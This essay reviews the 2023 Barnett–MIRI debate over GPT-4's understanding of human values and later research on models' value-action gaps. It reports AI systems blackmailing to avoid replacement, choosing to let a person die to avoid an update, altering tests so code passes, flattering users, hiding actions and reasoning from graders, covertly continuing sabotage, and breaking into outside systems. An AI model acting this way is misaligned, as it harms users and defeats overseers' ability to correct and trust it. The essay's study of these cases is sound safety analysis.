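If training has an independent 99% chance of getting each bit of a goal right, the chance of getting every bit right is 99% for one bit, about 37% for a hundred bits and roughly 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. Training doesn't install goals bit by bit, and one small error needn't ruin everything, but the example shows how the complexity of human values could matter even if the AI knows all about them.

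Yudkowsky conceded that this knowledge helps a little, and compared it to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is too strong, because perpetual motion is impossible, whereas MIRI's researchers worked on alignment for years in the hope of solving it.

Barnett replied that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting, because his post was about a function that people can consult, not about understanding. TekhneMakre, a commenter who thought Yudkowsky's argument still worked, agreed that Yudkowsky seemed to have missed this distinction and admitted skimming past it too. Barnett had added a clarifying paragraph after publishing, but he said the version all three men answered already made the same point elsewhere.

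Lauro Langosco, another commenter, traced the confusion to an ambiguity in Barnett's claim, which he took to mean that MIRI thought an AI wouldn't both understand human values and report them honestly. Langosco still thought this was false, because he had never seen MIRI claim that an AI with GPT-4's understanding and willingness to answer would be hard to build. Barnett replied that MIRI didn't need to have made that exact claim, since it had said that specifying values would be hard.

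Once Bensinger saw the distinction, he said MIRI had never considered such a function an important part of the problem. Barnett quoted the Arbital page on the ideal value function, which says that having one "probably solves the whole problem". This seems to contradict Bensinger's claim, though "the whole problem" may mean only the problem of identifying values, which the page's preceding sentence discusses. Barnett himself was unsure how to read the phrase.

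Yudkowsky's account of the history is accurate about superintelligence but doesn't fully answer Barnett. One reader pointed out that GPT-4 isn't a superintelligence, so old statements about what a superintelligence would know are irrelevant. Barnett was asking whether anyone had expected a much weaker and safer system to supply usable judgements first.

### What training can punish

Thoth Hermes, a commenter, asked why it should be so much harder to get values into an AI's preferences than into its predictions. If a model can identify human values when asked, their complexity doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Bensinger answered that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. A reasoning flaw that spoils an AI's understanding of human psychology will probably also spoil its understanding of economics and astrophysics, so training on almost any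 difficult task tends to correct it, whereas caring less about people needn't make an AI any worse at astrophysics.

Bensinger used the world economy as an example. Developers who want an AI to understand the economy can give it good habits of reasoning and some basic knowledge, and it will work out the rest. They have no such shortcut if they want it to value one particular complicated state of the economy for its own sake. He concluded that complexity multiplies the difficulty of instilling preferences but isn't the only cause of it.

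A commenter called 1a3orn objected that this depends on what the trainers choose to penalise. Training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model did. Developers could devote half of the training examples and half of the test examples to good conduct, and bad conduct would then raise the loss as much as false beliefs do.

In reply, Bensinger imagined developers who want an AI to fill the universe with diamonds. Training instead gives it the goal of calculating digits of pi, along with the belief that it will serve this goal best by making diamonds, perhaps because it has worked out what its programmers want. The AI behaves just as they hoped. If models A and B produce the same output on every training example, then

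loss(A) = loss(B)

and the loss alone gives training no reason to prefer the model that really wants diamonds. Bensinger added that skills tend to come together, whereas an AI with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the other half. Nor can trainers mark an AI down for destroying the world, because they would be dead.

1a3orn thought training does supply the missing half. A model that has learned not to lie, but not that it may lie to Nazis, can still be penalized in training, and that feedback later teaches it the exception. 1a3orn also complained that MIRI discusses what minds in general tend towards without mentioning any training method, although developers control every adjustment that training makes.

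The objection is right about any behaviour that trainers can see and judge, and Bensinger's slogan is too broad if it means that training can't penalise bad behaviour. His example of the pi-calculating AI still holds, because finer feedback can't separate two models that behave identically throughout training. But that AI has to be clever enough to know what its makers want and to play along, and a weaker model with a wrong goal would be more likely to reveal it. How often training produces an AI like Bensinger's is an empirical question, and the two of them argued about it without experimental evidence.

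Thoth Hermes suggested that an AI can also suffer for having bad preferences, because other agents may destroy or modify it if its goals threaten them. This holds while those agents are stronger than the AI, but not once it reaches the danger threshold, so it explains why weak models might behave well and gives little reassurance about strong ones.

### A short message and a telephone

Barnett thought a working judge would make the target smaller, because the AI's goal could then be as short as "ask GPT what is good." One commenter replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. That instruction is short too, but nobody thinks it solves alignment, and calling a moral philosopher or Paul Christiano wouldn't help either. Anyone who finds GPT-4 encouraging therefore has to explain how it helps in a way that calling a person doesn't.

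Several readers tried to answer Barnett. One wrote that people an AI consults by phone don't know the situation, can't absorb all of its details, and are slower and less clever than the AI. The reader argued that a language model built into the AI would have none of these limits, and compared using one to consulting someone as smart as you are who is plugged into your brain and shares your train of thought. A commenter called Writer added that a model could train another AI much faster, and for much longer, than any person could.

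Another reader explained how the problem had changed. In the older picture, developers would build an AI from parts that reason well but contain nothing about human values. The AI would work those values out only while running, so developers couldn't point to them when they wrote its goal. Language models learn concepts of human values beforehand, and developers may be able to point to those concepts directly. The reader admitted that this is hard at present because people can't interpret or steer these models well.

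This is a good answer to the telephone argument, but it doesn't quite defend the post. In Barnett's argument, GPT-4 answers questions in text, which is closer to a phone call than to a concept inside the AI making the choices. Connecting an AI's own concept of human values to its choices is a more promising idea, but nobody in the exchange described how to do this.

A commenter who didn't care who had said what suggested measuring how complex a goal is relative to what the AI already knows. Let W be the AI's model of the world and K(G | W) the number of bits needed to pick out goal G for something that already has W. Human values might take an enormous number of bits on their own but very few given W. However, W also shortens the description of rival goals, such as getting high ratings from people. Suppose that training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit halves a goal's chances.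 For the right goal V and a rival R that does equally well in training,

chance of V / chance of R = 2^(K(R | W) − K(V | W))

Suppose the right goal, V, takes 20 bits to describe, and a wrong goal, R, that scores equally well takes 15. R is then 32 times as likely. So a good knowledge of human values is not enough. The right goal must also be simpler than the wrong goals that score equally well, and we can't tell from GPT-4's answers to moral questions whether it is.

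Daniel Kokotajlo pressed Barnett for a concrete plan. He asked whether Barnett meant that developers should ask a future model which outcomes are good and use its answers to reward an agent in training, assuming a solution to inner alignment, the problem of getting the agent to pursue what the training rewards. Barnett said this was roughly his proposal, with caveats, and thought the general strategy had a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction.

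Kokotajlo thought that assuming a solution to inner alignment came close to assuming a solution to alignment itself. He also described an agent that wants only high marks from the judge. If it read a research paper containing harmful text that tricks the judge into giving top marks, it would produce that text, even after training, when nobody is giving marks. Barnett had acknowledged that a human-level judge could have flaws of this sort. He hoped that millions of roughly human-level AIs with good values would help people fix them.

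### Whether GPT-4 only predicts values

Another commenter challenged Yudkowsky's distinction. People kept saying that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, and the commenter asked what they had seen inside the model that they would be less likely to see if it did have them.

Max H, who was sceptical that GPT-4 has preferences, said he would accept that a complete simulation of a human brain cared about things. For anything else, he would want at least a roughly human-level system that could pursue goals by itself. He added that "predictor" describes the model literally, because its only output is a set of probabilities for the next piece of text, and a programmer decides what to do with them.

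That describes the output but not how the model arrives at it, as Max H said. The challenger replied that developers can change how models behave, for instance by making them flatter users less, and thought this was real evidence of control over what motivates them. Neither had a test that could distinguish a model that holds a value from one that only predicts it. Without such a test, the claim that GPT-4 doesn't care is no better supported than the claim that it does.

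*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives later evidence about the first stage of training, in which a model learns only to predict text. Even after a great deal of scaling, it reports, this stage still produces predictors and not agents with aims of their own. Its author has lowered the risk estimate for this stage from 5–10% to 1–5%, but warns that the pattern may yet break. The finding partly supports both sides, since it suggests that what a model learns about values at this stage is only knowledge, as Yudkowsky says, but also that no hostile agent is forming. Companies then train their chatbots further, so this evidence doesn't settle what GPT-4 was like when OpenAI released it.

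VojtaKovarik thought Barnett had misrepresented MIRI, but he gave up the claim that GPT-4 doesn't care about our preferences. He thought current language models do care, and that the problem was always to get powerful AIs to care robustly. By this he meant that they should have no competing aims, apply the right values in new situations, and keep those values under much greater pressure to achieve results. He said he would change his mind if there were a language model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs. People can run this test on existing models, as Popper asked of anyone who revises a theory, though critics could still call the revision another moved line.

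### Two meanings of "human values"

One reader of the comments suggested that Barnett and most commenters used "human values" to mean what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in some situation. The reader took MIRI to mean something like coherent extrapolated volition, the conclusions people would reach with much more knowledge and thought. GPT-4 can report ordinary opinions, as can most people. The reader thought that working out people's ideal conclusions would be about as difficult as making new scientific discoveries, and far beyond GPT-4.

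The reader quoted a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky called the real problem "one of communication". He argued that people have to convey to the AI where the boundary of a category like "good" lies, and that no set of training examples can show the whole boundary because people haven't yet imagined most of the borderline cases. The passage partly supports Barnett's history, because Yudkowsky made conveying values central to the problem. But he was asking for more than the ordinary judgements that GPT-4 had learned.

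Barnett agreed that the full problem was as hard as the reader said, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had advised starting with an AI built for a limited task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. An Arbital page says that this might reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Such an AI needs to recognise an acceptable plan but doesn't need a complete theory of the good. Barnett thought GPT-4 was substantial progress towards that, because it does what users mean, notices when a request is ambiguous, and finishes small jobs safely.

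MIRI's defenders disagreed with one another about the standard an AI must meet. Vaniver argued that "pretty good" moral judgement isn't good enough for an AI with great power. Barnett asked whether a very moral and intelligent human who became godlike would destroy the world. Vaniver answered "probably yes", though some people might be good and wise enough not to. Vaniver added that being a good neighbour doesn't make someone a good judge or general, and that people have thought very little about how to be a good god-emperor.

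Bensinger didn't think the two sides were divided over the moral standard. He would settle for a corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction and lets people shut it down. He guessed that making an AI corrigible takes fewer bits than making it behave like a trustworthy person, which takes far fewer than extrapolated volition. He would be satisfied if such an AI built the equipment to scan human brains and run them on computers, then switched itself off. But he thought even this would take a great many bits, and that training an AI to be highly competent works against corrigibility. If he's right, the difference between the two meanings of "human values" matters less than it seems to, because better moral judgement wouldn't remove the difficulty.

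Barnett asked Soares to name something that people can do but that models won't be able to do by about 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text written up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the upcoming models to come up with anything like extrapolated volition on their own. He warned that this tests the relevant ability only indirectly. Still, somebody could check the prediction without waiting for a superintelligence.

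### What each side granted

A commenter called dsj returned to the example of Mickey Mouse's broom. MIRI had said repeatedly that nobody knew how to get a general AI to do a simple household task without dangerous side effects, and dsj considered GPT-4 to be roughly a general AI. Bensinger, who had worked on the write-ups, answered that the cauldron was a toy problem in the theory of rational agents. He said it is strangely hard to formally describe a powerful agent that fills a cauldron and then stops, and MIRI hoped that mathematicians would find this annoying enough to solve. He added that whether an existing program could fill a bucket had never seemed relevant.

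Bensinger's account fits the theoretical work MIRI was doing, and Soares did limit the claims in his talk to systems that model their surroundings well. But he gave the talk at Google, where the audience could easily have taken the broom as a forecast. Bensinger now thinks Yudkowsky's strawberry is the better example.

People on both sides made other concessions, some about the past and some about AI itself.

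| Who | What they granted | About |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | He and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to be so good at language before it matched people at general science | History |
| Bensinger | MIRI should have said more clearly how much inner alignment mattered | History |
| Soares, in a remark Barnett quotes | Language models won't find humanity completely foreign, which removes one possible reason for worry | The world |
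| A commenter arguing MIRI's side | Language models are a small update in favour of alignment, and deep learning is a huge one against it | The world |
| Mowshowitz | GPT-4's common sense has to be more than zero evidence that alignment is easier | The world |
| hairyfigment, a commenter | Alignment now looks easier for an effort like the Manhattan Project, though nobody is on track to solve it | The world |
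| Barnett | GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares about human values or that alignment as a whole is easy | The world |
| Barnett | An AI with almost all human values could still be catastrophic if it had one of them wrong | The world |

Bensinger's concession about language supports Barnett's explanation for the old essays. Gallabytes, another commenter, went further and said Yudkowsky had clearly thought a major part of the problem was that AIs wouldn't understand human concepts until about the time of superintelligence. Bensinger was pretty sure that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI would become good at language years before superintelligence, Yudkowsky would not have said this solved a major part of alignment. Bensinger's opinion carries some weight because he had worked with Yudkowsky for ten years, but it can't be tested.

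Bensinger then asked for concrete ways that good language ability makes superintelligence safer. One reader suggested making AIs think in text that people can read. Bensinger agreed that such ideas were worth trying, and MIRI had pursued one itself in its Visible Thoughts project, but he denied that this idea, or several like it, would solve a major part of the problem. By this point they were disagreeing about how much such ideas would help, not about what anyone had written in 2008.

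A pessimist can accept Barnett's evidence and still be more worried than before, as in the comment that weighs a small gain from language models against a huge loss from deep learning. The loss is that nobody can read a trained network as they would read a program. Noosphere89 objected that developers can inspect and change every number inside a model. Another commenter replied that access isn't the same as understanding. That seems right, because developers can see every number without knowing what the numbers mean.

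The same comment argues that nobody should put a model's idea of everyday morality in charge of a superintelligence anyway. Developers would want it to value things like corrigibility and having little impact, which the comment claims are missing from the training text because people don't value them themselves. A reader answered that people write about these ideas, so models can learn them, and that corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". The reply is convincing about what models can learn, but it doesn't show that a model would adopt these ideas as its own.

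### Later verdicts

At the end of 2024, Seth Herd nominated Barnett's post, with some reluctance, for LessWrong's annual review of the previous year's posts, calling it "extremely important but not well executed". He thought the discussion had made essentially no progress, probably because of Barnett's confrontational tone. He worried that if experts remain divided without knowing why, their public statements will nearly cancel each other out. Barnett agreed that the post was not well executed.

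Another reviewer wrote that almost everyone in the community changed their minds between about 2007 and 2023, and that many had forgotten doing so. According to the reviewer, people in 2007 thought that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, and that it would kill them before they could use the result. By 2023, a language model had extracted a rough version, and people were still alive to use it. The reviewer also thought much of the early criticism attacked Barnett for claims he hadn't made.

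Yudkowsky added a preface in 2024 denying that "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" is about an AI, and the same reviewer found the denial implausible. A further comment complained that such denials come without evidence or a better reading, and that someone who read the essays in 2024 knows what they say better than someone who remembers them from 2008. That is a fair warning about memory, but an author still knows things about his own intentions that his text may not show, and the preface's main point does appear in the 2007 essay. The preface doesn't quite say that the story had no bearing on AI, which would be harder to believe of a genie story by someone who was writing about AI at the time.

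Martin Randall, discussing the post with Barnett, argued that Yudkowsky's older writing never implied that GPT-4 would fail to represent human values. Yudkowsky had traced those values to evolution, whose results are stored in the genome, so they can't be more complicated than the genome. Randall estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times bigger than the genome, which leaves plenty of room for them. He would be surprised if a model much smaller than the genome could represent human values accurately. Barnett replied that simplicity wasn't his main point. He cared more that developers now have a statement of human values that is easy to obtain and usable for training AIs.

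Randall agreed that this was a real change. He matched it to part of one item on Yudkowsky's 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect disaster, and calculated that the rest were "sufficient to kill us ~42.5 times". He was joking, but the count shows how someone can accept Barnett's whole argument and lower their estimate of the danger only slightly. The count depends on the other items being sound and each being fatal by itself, which the critics don't accept.

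In a discussion of the old essay, one reader wrote that machines now easily compute very complicated functions, including versions of human values that would have looked like magic in 2007. The reader thought any remaining difficulty lay in getting such a function to serve as the AI's own values. A reply defended the essay's literal point, that nobody can say what they want by listing simple physical conditions. Both can be right, because GPT-4 learned what people want from an enormous amount of human writing, not from a list.

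## Whether models act on the values they can state

When Barnett and his opponents argued about GPT-4 in 2023, they had almost no measurements of whether a model's behavior matched its answers to moral questions. Many tests since then have found that models mostly judge as people do but are less reliable at acting on those judgements, though some of the studies overstate the gap.

### How closely models match human judgement

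*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which 299 American adults read moral evaluations without being told whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, the adults rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to GPT-4's style. The human answers came from undergraduates and there were only ten pairs, so outscoring them was not a major achievement.

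*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) compared the verdicts of seven models and five people on 500 short moral scenarios, with three of the people judging each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of the three on 88 to 89% of the scenarios, and the people agreed with one another 88% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the models, because a majority is easier to match than a single person.

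Machidon and colleagues also asked for reasons. When people or models judged an everyday action wrong, they picked from ten principles such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. The researchers scored each pair of judges by

overlap = principles both chose / principles either chose

Two people's reasons overlapped by 0.42 on average, a person's and a model's by 0.35, and those of two of the three strongest models by 0.69. The researchers correctly conclude that agreement on verdicts can hide disagreement about reasons. But their human judges often disagreed about reasons too, only a little less than a person and a model did.

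Models match human moral judgments less closely when people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the share of model and human judgments that found the behaviour acceptable. The shares were close when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points, often because they gave the same verdict nearly every time. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 82% of their mentions of values, compared with 35% for people's top ten.

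This is a poor result for a model meant to represent a whole community. It is weaker evidence against Barnett's claim that GPT-4 judges about as well as an ordinary person, since an ordinary person asked the same question thirty times would probably also give the same verdict each time.

A bigger problem with his suggestion that a model's answers could serve as a "human value function" is whose values they would reflect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly by educated Americans. Critics objected when its makers presented it as a future source of moral judgement and not just a record of what those people thought. The survey also reports that large models share people's average preferences in dilemmas about self-driving cars, but hold them almost without exception, while people are more divided. It adds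 that how well the models' answers match people's depends on the language of the question.

### What models say and what they choose

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each option expressed one of ten basic values, such as security, benevolence or power. Ten models answered the questions and completed a standard questionnaire about their values. Forty-seven people completed the same questionnaire and a sample of the scenarios.

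On average, the models' choices closely matched the people's, with a correlation of 0.99, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly. Individual people varied widely, while any two models were nearly identical. But questionnaire answers predicted choices poorly for both groups, with a correlation of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. With only ten values to compare, that difference is very weak evidence that models act on their stated values less than people do.

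A wider study by Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, covered 56 values in 12 countries and 11 areas of life, which makes 7,392 combinations. For each one, seven models said whether they agreed with the value, then chose between an action that expressed it and one that didn't. Shen and colleagues call the result an "alignment rate", and the best model, GPT-4o-mini, scored only 0.56. That sounds as though models go against their word nearly half the time, but the formula is

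rate = 2B / (2B + M)

where M is the number of mismatches and B the number of times that a model rejected a value and also declined to act on it. GPT-4o-mini had 1,144 mismatches, so B was roughly 740. The other 5,500 or so combinations, in which it endorsed a value and then acted on it, don't enter the formula at all. Counted simply, GPT-4o-mini's answers matched its choices about 85% of the time, and the seven models had mismatches on 14 to 19% of combinations.

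Some of those mismatches are hardly hypocrisy. In one, a model disagreed with the value of "social power" and then chose an option beginning "I make decisions for my team, delegate tasks effectively". A manager who dislikes domination could still do that every day. One of the researchers checked 7,106 mismatches for possible harms, and the harms listed add up to 480, mostly discrimination.

The size of the gap between models' stated values and their choices also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when models could answer "neutral" about their values, the preferences they did state correlated much better with their later choices. When they could also stay neutral about the choices, many did so very often, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A forced choice can make a weak preference look like a failure to act on a stated value.

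Still, the gap doesn't seem to be only an artefact. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios in which they stated values, reasoned, and then wrote dialogue. Reasoning about the values first didn't close the gap, and checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than correcting the reasoning. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) offers more hopeful evidence. It examined whether models change a decision once the values behind each option are spelled out, and found that larger models, and models with more training in good behaviour, generally changed their decisions less.

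Almost all of these "actions" are choices that the model never carries out. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) comes closer to testing action by making 20 models carry out the tasks they choose, and finds that they share similar preferences about which questions and jobs to take. But its tasks don't tempt the models to do wrong. Evidence of how models act when tempted has to come from tests built to tempt them and from what has gone wrong in use.

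### The six cases

Yudkowsky and Soares collected six such cases in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are

- an early version of Claude Opus 4 that schemed and blackmailed in tests
- several companies' models that chose to let a person die, in a scenario invented by Anthropic, to avoid an update
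- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks
- xAI's Grok praising Hitler
- ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update
- chatbots that drew users into delusions.

They write that the list looks "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". According to that theory, training gives a model strange aims that usually happen to coincide with being helpful.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model worked for an imaginary company and learned from emails that the company would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail 84% of the time, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*. Quartz reports that Anthropic said it had designed the scenario to leave the model few alternatives. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*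 quotes the company as calling extreme actions outside such tests "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models.

Opus 4 seems to have understood what it was doing. According to its system card, quoted in Doug Belshaw's *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, the model nearly always described its actions openly. But it's unclear whether it took the situation to be real, since novelists also understand the blackmail they write about.

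Yudkowsky and Soares write that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "regularly" cheated, but the system card they quote uses "occasionally". The model sometimes made a program pass its tests without solving the problem, or changed the tests. This might have started as a misunderstanding, since some users literally ask it to "make the tests pass". But one user described a model that apologised when he caught it and then cheated again in less obvious places, which a misunderstanding doesn't explain.

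The flattery case is less clear. In April 2025, OpenAI's instructions told ChatGPT to "try to match the user's vibe", so when it gushed at enthusiastic users, it was partly following a badly specified instruction. OpenAI replaced the instruction within days, but the flattery continued in a milder form, so the instruction wasn't the whole cause.

In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that ChatGPT has encouraged users' delusions despite knowing that this is harmful. When asked in general, it will explain why nobody should encourage a person who is losing touch with reality, but hours into a conversation with such a person, it has told them they are brilliant. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a man admitted that encouraging delusions was harmful and kept doing it to his friends, we wouldn't want to give him great power, whatever his reasons.

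A case Yudkowsky and Soares take from the New York Times complicates this. One chatbot led a man named Allan Brooks into a delusion, and he escaped it partly by consulting another, which immediately identified the claims as baseless. Reporters then found that the second chatbot would also go along with the delusion in a long enough conversation. To me, this looks more like judgement failing under pressure than a settled aim. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for something similar when they suggest that ChatGPT may temporarily lose access to what it knows. Either way, the second chatbot's good answers to short questions didn't predict what it would do six hours into a conversation.

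Yudkowsky and Soares don't say what Grok's makers had told it to do, so the case can't show whether Grok misunderstood its instructions or disobeyed them.

### Rare and human, or strange underneath

Barnett and colleagues answer that all six behaviours are "distinctly human, not alien", because Hitler was a person, and people blackmail, cheat and flatter. They add that most chatbots never behave this way, and that AIs morally similar to humans should be acceptable if superintelligent humans would be.

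Barnett and colleagues are right that the list is badly chosen as evidence for alien minds. The same page of the supplement has stranger examples that they don't discuss and that are harder to find in a human biography. Two chatbots drifted into gibberish when left to talk to each other, and a Claude model kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. But a model's resemblance to humans is not very reassuring when the humans it resembles are blackmailers. Their argument requires models to resemble decent people, not just people in general.

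Even rare failures add up when there are enough conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares put ChatGPT's daily users at nearly 200 million in August 2025. If each had one conversation a day and one in a million went badly wrong, there would be about 200 bad conversations a day. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice. This is a fair warning about averages, but it doesn't show which motive a given model has, and acting nicely 95% of the time is still better evidence of decent motives than doing so 50% of the time.

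Barnett and colleagues also discount failures caused by deliberately bizarre prompts, since there is no reason to think a superintelligence would be surrounded by people trying to trick it. That is reasonable for such prompts, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an ordinary hacking test.

### What each side expects of the next model

Barnett and colleagues' argument implies that the next model should show familiar faults less often. They point to OpenAI's record of patching its models and say the most plausible future risks already have precedents, such as flattery and scoring well without doing the work.

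Yudkowsky and Soares also expect familiar faults to fade. They wrote in August 2025 that companies would probably find ways to reduce AI-induced psychosis, but that other problems would then keep appearing because training suppresses symptoms and leaves the cause. OpenAI's report that GPT-5 cut flattering replies from 14.5% to under 6% in a targeted test is therefore consistent with both theories. The theories differ on whether fixing one fault also prevents faults that nobody trained against.

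Anthropic has run a test close to that one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three constructed situations, which tested for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They measured the training text in tokens, which are pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
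|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of refusing to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also explains its values | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of correct behaviour barely helped until they included reasons. Conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma worked just as well with a small fraction of the text, although the model did not face the dilemma itself.

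The results outside the three situations matter more for this dispute. Training on situations like the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in Anthropic's separate audit of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted this. But the model trained on advice also did better on the audit, which they doubted companies could achieve.

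In these experiments, practice at advising other people improved the model's own behavior. This also bears on Bensinger's 2023 argument that an AI with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the rest. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, also from the supplement, discusses an earlier result pointing the same way, in which models tuned to write flawed code began declaring themselves Nazis. If bad traits come together, good ones may too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as "a positive update, albeit a minor one". They doubt that a model's idea of goodness is accurate enough for a superintelligence to pursue, and they think a model can have the idea without being motivated by it.

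*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a reason for more optimism about whether models understand the values they state. Their training begins with an enormous amount of human writing, so they have to learn early on what people mean by honesty or helpfulness. Their concepts of these values are therefore plausibly human-like, but that doesn't settle how much the concepts govern what models do.

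Neither side's account fits the source of the blackmail very well. Kutasov and colleagues traced it mainly to the first stage of training, and to later safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. Faced with a dramatic situation and tools to act with, the model seems to have defaulted to how AIs behave in fiction. It misbehaved much more when the test gave it a name other than Claude, and less after the researchers trained it on new stories about admirable AIs. So the behaviour came from people, as Barnett and colleagues would say, but from our stories about machines rather than from human drives. If that's right, Opus 4 may have had no particular wish to survive, and the worry is how easily it took on a fictional role.

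skybrian's *Teaching Claude why* quotes Anthropic's summary that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation, compared with rates of up to 96% for Opus 4. All these figures come from the company that sells the models. The test is also famous by now. Kutasov and colleagues chose models for their experiments that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published it, and newer models may well have read about it.

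### The record in 2026

The most detailed 2026 evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) object to this comparison in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* because people can choose not to climb a mountain.

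The model's system card describes several incidents. An early version that was asked to stop one job stopped others as well, which could easily be carelessness, but other incidents can't be. Early versions tried to hide what they had done, and when researchers examined the model's internal activity during some of these episodes, they found activity associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. In one training episode, the model considered how to hide what it was doing from the program grading it, and left this out of its written reasoning. A model that hides an action has at least some idea that somebody would object to it. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic called the final one "greatly improved" without claiming that the behaviour had gone.

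The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether the model would sabotage research. The model didn't do so when given an ordinary task. When the institute gave it work in which sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of earlier models, mostly covertly. The model also went along with deluded users in long conversations, which similarly began in the middle of something bad. The institute's result is also harder to dismiss as the model telling a story, because open sabotage would have made a better story.

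Good results are harder to interpret when a model may suspect it is being tested. In about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, most often in situations that matter for loss of control, such as being shut down. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target. OpenAI didn't treat the question as settled, since it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

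### Misunderstanding or disobedience

In most of these cases the model could have stated the rule it was breaking. The exceptions are the early flattery, which OpenAI had partly asked for; the jobs that Mythos Preview stopped by mistake or out of impatience; and Grok, for which there is too little evidence. Some of the cheating may have begun as a misreading, but it continued after correction. The models that blackmailed people, concealed things or encouraged delusions all had a good grasp of what people would think.

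This supports Yudkowsky's point that a model can know what is right without caring about it. Barnett never denied that, but GPT-4's sensible moral answers now look like weak evidence about how a model will behave when it has tools, a goal and a long task. A company can learn almost nothing about whether its next model will break into somebody's computers by asking the model whether that would be wrong.

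Acting against stated values doesn't show that a model has alien goals. People also act against theirs, about as often as models do according to Huang and colleagues, and hidden aims aren't needed to explain it. Training reduced blackmail, the best-studied failure, and worked best when it taught reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that the symptoms would go and the cause would remain, which so far describes the cruder fixes better than the careful ones. I count this as modest evidence for the critics about current models. It is much weaker evidence about a model able to defeat its overseers, because each correction depended on somebody noticing the fault, and the newest models have started to hide their faults.
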